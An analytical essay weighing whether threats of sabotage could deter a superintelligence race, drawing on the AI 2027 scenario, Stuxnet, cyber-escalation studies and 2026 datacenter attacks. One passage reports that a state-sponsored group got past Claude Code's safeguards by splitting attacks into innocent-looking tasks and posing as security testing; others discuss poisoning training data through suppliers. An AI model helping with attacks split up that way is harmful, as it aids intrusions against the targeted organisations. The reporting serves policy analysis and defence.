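A state that threatens to sabotage a dangerous project has to be able to recognise one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons this is difficult. Chips and datacenters are imperfect signs of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. Progress may come too quickly for intelligence agencies to follow. The work is spread across many companies and sites. And spying on a rival to measure its progress looks much like spying to steal its methods, so observation can raise tensions.

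Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised senior American officials even though their government had been watching Chinese AI for years. With similar gaps in its intelligence, the US might attack needlessly because it misread a stockpile of chips meant for ordinary cloud services as a bid for superintelligence, or fail to attack because it missed a real breakthrough.

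Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also expect an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research entirely on their own, to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and interfere. The first reply is fair but incomplete, because a state that promises to attack on certain evidence makes misreading that evidence more dangerous. As for the second, OpenBrain's multiplier in the race ending rises from 25 in August to 1,000 in December. Those four months might be enough to launch a cyberattack prepared in advance, but they would leave little time to escalate in steps, with pauses for the rival to reconsider.

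Wildeford and Delaney, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also doubt that states could agree on a red line. AI improves gradually, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear launch, so the leader could advance in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war. They call this a "salami slicing problem".

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully automated recursion, and add that vague lines can deter too. American generals have suggested that the US might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed willing to test the threshold. This is a good reply to the claim that deterrence needs exact thresholds. The example is less helpful for automated research, which is likely to arrive gradually, with humans doing a little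 less each month, whereas an attack on a power grid has victims and a date.

Retaliation in AI 2027 has an advantage over MAIM here because it responds to a definite event, the theft of the weights, and in the story it is obvious who did it. A president could announce the penalty beforehand, and China would know whether it had crossed the line. But it is hard to find a penalty that is worse for China than going without Agent-2 and less dangerous than a war.

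### Would the target give in or hit back?

Wildeford and Delaney consider retaliation the biggest problem for MAIM. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said the US might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance later to the risk of nuclear war now. If the US expects them to make that choice, their threat of sabotage won't restrain the US.

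Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates a similar case that he, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had made for RAND. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. A state close to superintelligence would also have reason to hurry, since finishing first might allow it to block the attack. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's research in near-paranoia.

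Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real act of aggression, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. They add that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack, because the sabotage itself stops the project. Even if they are right about who started it, the target's leaders may disagree, and escalation depends on how those leaders respond. Secrecy might help an attacker avoid reprisals, but it would be an odd basis for a policy that also calls for clear warnings.

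Delaney has put rough numbers on the whole argument, taking China as the side that is behind:

| Step in the argument | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But by his definitions, the first two steps are enough for a six-month delay, and their product is 42%. The 25% is better understood as the chance that the US also gives in. The other 17 percentage points are the chance that China does real damage and the US keeps racing anyway. These are one researcher's judgments, and he treats the steps as largely independent. Still, Delaney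 takes the strategic case seriously enough to set it out in detail, and even he thinks MAIM will more likely than not fail to restrain the leader.

### Why the side that is behind may act drastically

Scott Alexander raises a similar worry in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he speaks only for himself. He asks what Russia should have done if it had learned that America would get nuclear weapons the following year. It could surrender or try "some desperate gambit" to destroy the American programme. He thinks superintelligence would give its first owner a comparable advantage, perhaps enough to replace a foreign government without bloodshed. If China expected to reach superintelligence three months after America, it might consider missile strikes on American datacenters. In the best case, both sides would see this coming and agree on a joint project instead.

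The Soviet Union lived with an American nuclear monopoly for four years, until 1949, without launching a desperate attack. It spied on the American programme and built its own bomb. China may well expect to catch up in AI the same way, and Delaney lists this as a reason why it might never need to sabotage anyone. The comparison with the Soviet Union fails if superintelligence turns a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

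American retaliation affects this choice in two ways. The more it succeeds, the harder it makes stealing and copying, which are China's peaceful way of catching up. It also gives Beijing some evidence of how Washington would use a larger advantage. Neither effect seems large after February's feeble attacks. AI 2027 doesn't attribute the Chinese hawks' calls for action against Taiwan in August to those attacks. The 40% slowdown at the end of the year would have larger effects, since it would hit a country already afraid of falling behind for good.

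Hidden sabotage could also make war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is stronger. A state that doesn't know hackers have compromised its systems may enter a confrontation too confidently, and both sides may go to war expecting to win. During a standoff over Taiwan, for example, a hidden bug could mislead China's leaders about how well their AI would work.

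Mazarr would rather have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while hiding, dispersing and defending their own. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment that would justify a preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making America's AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, worry that a heavily fortified project looks like a bid for dominance.

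The slowdown ending of AI 2027 gives some support to each side. China considers going to war even during the cyberwarfare deadlock, because it fears America's larger supply of compute. Good defences make sabotage less tempting but do not reduce the fear of losing. Mazarr proposes promises of restraint to address that fear, but admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

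### Does the story make retaliation look natural?

Another criticism is that AI 2027, though written as a warning, could help bring about the race it describes. Chinese AI is unsafe in both endings, and the only AI that turns out to be safe is American, so readers may come to see protecting humanity and beating China as the same task. Officials who see it that way could regard sabotaging DeepCent as a safety measure.

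The columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance, who had read AI 2027, whether the US could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. His answer shows that the race with China influences his thinking, but American politicians talked about beating China long before 2025, and he did not rule out a pause.

Kokotajlo and colleagues deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and write that they hope the events they depict will not happen. The race ending also gives readers little reason to favor racing, since America's refusal to slow down leads to the death of nearly everyone. Kokotajlo has described the government in AI 2027 as incompetent and influenced by corporate lobbyists. On that view, the February cyberattacks are the kind of thing such a government would do under pressure, and a competent one might have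 secured Agent-2 and had nothing to retaliate for.

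## The real record: sabotage, theft and AI hacking outside the story

The closest precedent for an attack on the CDZ is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It attacked the plant at Natanz where Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin gas at very high speed. The plant's control systems were behind an air gap, as the CDZ is in AI 2027, but the worm could travel on removable drives that people carried inside. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings.

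Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that the machines had broken, because even this unreliable model did not usually fail in such numbers. Natanz had about 9,000 centrifuges, according to Dawn, so Iran lost roughly 11% of them. The loss was more serious than that percentage suggests, because Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total, leaving enough to build perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 more after the breakages.

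Estimates of the delay vary. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years. A follow-up study by Albright's group, quoted by *Iran Times*, found that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not "even delay" the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. Both estimates could be right if Iran had been planning to expand much faster. Iran limited the damage mainly by shutting down many groups of centrifuges for months, so some of the lost time came from its own precautions, as some of DeepCent's lost time does in the slowdown ending.

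Iranian hackers attacked American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco over the next few years, which many analysts see partly as revenge, but Iran did not respond with military force. Iran kept enriching uranium, and saboteurs later turned to cruder methods. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes an explosion and fire in July 2020 that destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, and further blasts in 2021. Albright thought the 2021 attackers wanted to destroy centrifuges rather than just cut the power, which is easy to restore.

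Stuxnet shows that an air gap can fail when people and equipment still have to go in and out. But its makers prepared for years and knew the plant's machines in detail, whereas the President in AI 2027 orders his attack soon after the theft. Bad instructions can also tear a centrifuge apart, while a computer chip usually survives bad software, so hackers would mostly delay DeepCent or spoil a model. A few months' delay mattered little to a nuclear programme that had already run for decades, but it could more than double DeepCent's two-month lag in August 2027.

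### Do cyberattacks escalate?

The Obama administration also used cyber operations against North Korean missile tests. The operations neither stopped the missile programme nor started a conflict. When an adviser later suggested cyber options to President Trump, Trump reportedly replied that "you and your cyber" were going to get him into a war.

Past cases give little support to that fear. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen analysed 272 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing websites. States rarely answered with anything more severe than the original attack. Only 11 of the 272 operations (4%) won even a temporary political concession, and in each case the attacker also used other pressure, such as sanctions or diplomacy.

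Of the 35 stronger responses, 25 were American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese operations, so the President's decision in AI 2027 is realistic. Under Obama, the US government answered Chinese hacking with covert operations, but it also negotiated a 2015 agreement with Beijing to limit economic attacks in cyberspace. In AI 2027, no agreement follows the theft.

These numbers are most relevant to the small, ineffective attacks of February 2027. Only about 40 of the 272 operations tried to damage or destroy something; the rest were spying or brief disruption. A newer version of the dataset, which the Modern War Institute describes, has 433 incidents, of which 10.7%, or about 46, were damaging attacks. States also choose which attacks to launch, and presumably avoid the ones they expect to start a war. The record is therefore weak evidence about a 40% slowdown of a project that China's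 leaders think their survival depends on.

In *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, Valeriano and Jensen gave 400 people, mostly students and military officers, a briefing on a hypothetical crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Half the participants had cyber options, and half of each group believed that the rival had already used cyber operations. Only 20 of the 400 wanted to escalate. When the rival had not used cyber operations, 57 out of 100 people with cyber options preferred to de-escalate, compared with 28 out of 100 without them.

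The President in AI 2027 faces a different situation because China has just carried out a major cyber theft. In the corresponding groups, having cyber options made almost no difference to people's first preference. Of 100 people with cyber options, 41 wanted to de-escalate, compared with 44 without. But the options did make people's final responses milder. An unusually forceful package was chosen by 29 people with cyber options and 48 without. A president who can order a cyberattack may therefore be less likely to order something worse. The experiment did not test how the target country would react.

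Two surveys come closer to that question. In a survey described in Good Authority, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans about attacks on US infrastructure. If a cyberattack killed thousands, 42% were willing to retaliate with airstrikes, compared with 55% if a conventional attack did the same. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reports a survey of 735 cadets at the US Military Academy about attacks whose sponsor could deny involvement, even if everybody knew who was responsible. Compared with an open attack, a deniable one made the cadets more likely to want to escalate, but they preferred less intense retaliation. If Chinese officers think similarly, hidden sabotage of DeepCent would tend to produce many small reprisals. But both surveys were of Americans, and neither was about losing a technological race.

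The most worrying result comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), a war game in which 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute. Some teams had a tool for hacking the enemy's nuclear command system, some had a vulnerability in their own, some had both and some had neither. In the more severe of two scenarios, 21% of the teams with only the hacking tool used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of those with both. None of the other teams did. Vulnerable teams were mostly cautious, while teams with the tool tended to be overconfident. If the groups were about equal in size, the 21% represents only around six teams, so the percentage is imprecise. Still, the danger in AI 2027 may come more from an American government that trusts its 50-fold hacking advantage in December than from a frightened China.

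Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, reviews both sides of this debate. Scholars who study actual cyber operations find little escalation, whereas most who study nuclear stability expect cyberattacks to make nuclear use more likely. Schneider argues that highly centralised command systems give states more reason to escalate deliberately, and that the most dangerous attacks are those that undermine trust in data. She is writing about nuclear forces, but the same reasoning would apply to the CDZ if China came to value it as much as its nuclear command. The CDZ is also highly centralised, and data poisoning works by making data untrustworthy.

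### How exposed are AI datacenters?

The main public study of sabotage against AI projects, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), is about American targets. The Harris brothers, who work at the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed over 100 specialists and inspected a large datacenter with former special forces soldiers. They concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs.

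Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report estimating that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion datacenter out of action for six months to a year. The report also relays an account of an attack on a top company's AI datacenter in which intellectual property was stolen. In another case, attackers targeted a single component and would have shut the facility down for months if they had succeeded. OpenAI responded that the weaknesses described by one of its former researchers appeared outdated.

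Outsiders can't check the $20,000 figure because the published study leaves out the method. The two incidents are second-hand accounts that name neither victim nor attacker. The general point is more convincing, because many essential datacenter parts come mostly or only from China and have waiting lists of several years, so breaking the right one can cause a long outage. This kind of sabotage doesn't require superhuman hacking, and it favours China, which makes the parts and could delay replacements. AI 2027's background forecast has Chinese sabotage slowing OpenBrain by only 5% even in December 2027, which looks low if American datacenters are still this exposed.

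Harris and Harris also describe a likely sequence in which China steals what it needs from a lab close to superintelligence, then secretly sabotages the lab while Chinese companies finish the work. A thief has good reason to sabotage its victim, because the delay gives it time to use what it stole. In AI 2027, the theft instead leads directly to American attacks. The brothers also want any American superintelligence project to help disrupt similar projects abroad from the start, whether or not a theft has occurred.

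### Copying American models, and Washington's response

Insiders told Harris and Harris for an earlier investigation that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. But no Chinese operation is publicly known to have taken the weights of a leading American model in the way AI 2027 depicts. American agencies instead describe distillation, which needs only a model's answers.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They got around regional blocks through a grey market of intermediaries, and saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk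 and sharing them among developers. The agencies believe the extraction significantly shortened development times.

Some of the dates in the accusation are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and both American models came out after mid-2025. The agencies may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models, or the dates may be wrong. The inconsistency doesn't undermine the broader claim, but it is a reason not to rely on the list for exactly who copied what.

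The agencies advise American companies to defend themselves by detecting suspicious accounts, sharing intelligence and subtly altering the answers they give suspected copiers to make copying less useful. The last measure resembles data poisoning but is milder. It can make a Chinese model worse without anyone entering a Chinese network, and it is aimed only at those who keep copying. That makes it attractive to a government that wants to punish copying without starting a cyberwar, although ordinary customers could get worse answers by mistake.

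The US government has also used the courts and trade policy. In 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking AI trade secrets to benefit Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The United States began limiting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, before the copying that the agencies describe, so the limits were not a response to it. No retaliatory sabotage of an AI project appears to be publicly known as of December 2026. A secret operation is still possible, since Stuxnet damaged centrifuges for months before security researchers discovered it.

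Distillation gives a president less reason to retaliate than the theft in AI 2027 does. It happens gradually, through millions of requests to products already on sale, and it doesn't copy the newest internal models. The White House therefore doesn't suddenly learn that China has the best American AI.

### AI hacking compared with the forecast

The background forecast was that AI would solve 80% of the Cybench hacking problems by December 2025 and all of them by December 2026. Real progress was at least that fast. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% in autumn 2025 with ten attempts per problem, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them in February 2026 with up to 30. Repeated attempts raise these scores, but hackers can usually try again too. Because AI can now solve nearly the whole benchmark, Cybench scores can't show whether the much steeper rise forecast for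 2027 is on course.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its AI coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers got past its safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to do security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per target. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

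The campaign supports AI 2027's picture of states using many AI agents to hack faster than people could. But its purpose was spying and its targets were connected to the internet, so it doesn't show that AI agents could damage a sealed site like the CDZ. Defenders are also getting help from AI. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and that Anthropic restricted access to it and planned to use it to protect important software.

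The same newsletter describes a wave of attacks in 2026 on companies that supply AI developers with software and data. Hackers installed backdoors on developers' computers and stole private data from Mercor, which provides training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's threat researchers linked one of the largest attacks to North Korea. The hackers auctioned Mercor's data and reportedly received a ransom, so they seem to have wanted money. A saboteur with the same access could instead have tried to alter the data before it reached the AI companies. This makes it more plausible that a saboteur could poison data through a supplier, one of the few methods that could also work against an air-gapped project.

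### Iranian strikes on datacenters

Physical attacks on datacenters have already happened. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, reported for the Associated Press that Amazon had confirmed structural damage, power failures, and water damage from putting out fires. The sites had guards and fences, which are meant to keep out intruders and can't stop drones. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages affected banking and payments.

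The damage lasted much longer than Amazon's first updates suggested. In September, about six months after the strikes, the company announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, each a separate group of datacenters. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The March drones may not have caused all of this damage, because Iran also claimed a cruise missile strike in July, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

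For an AI project, losing the computers would matter more than losing the data, because a trained model is easy to back up. Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions, and a company with datacenters around the world can keep operating after such a loss. DeepCent would find that harder, since most of its chips are in one place. The CDZ would probably also have air defences that a commercial datacenter in the Gulf lacks.

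The strikes support the view in AI 2027 that bombs and missiles can disable a large site for months, which cyberattacks often can't. They are little evidence of whether such a strike would start a war between nuclear powers, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and was already at war when it launched the drones.
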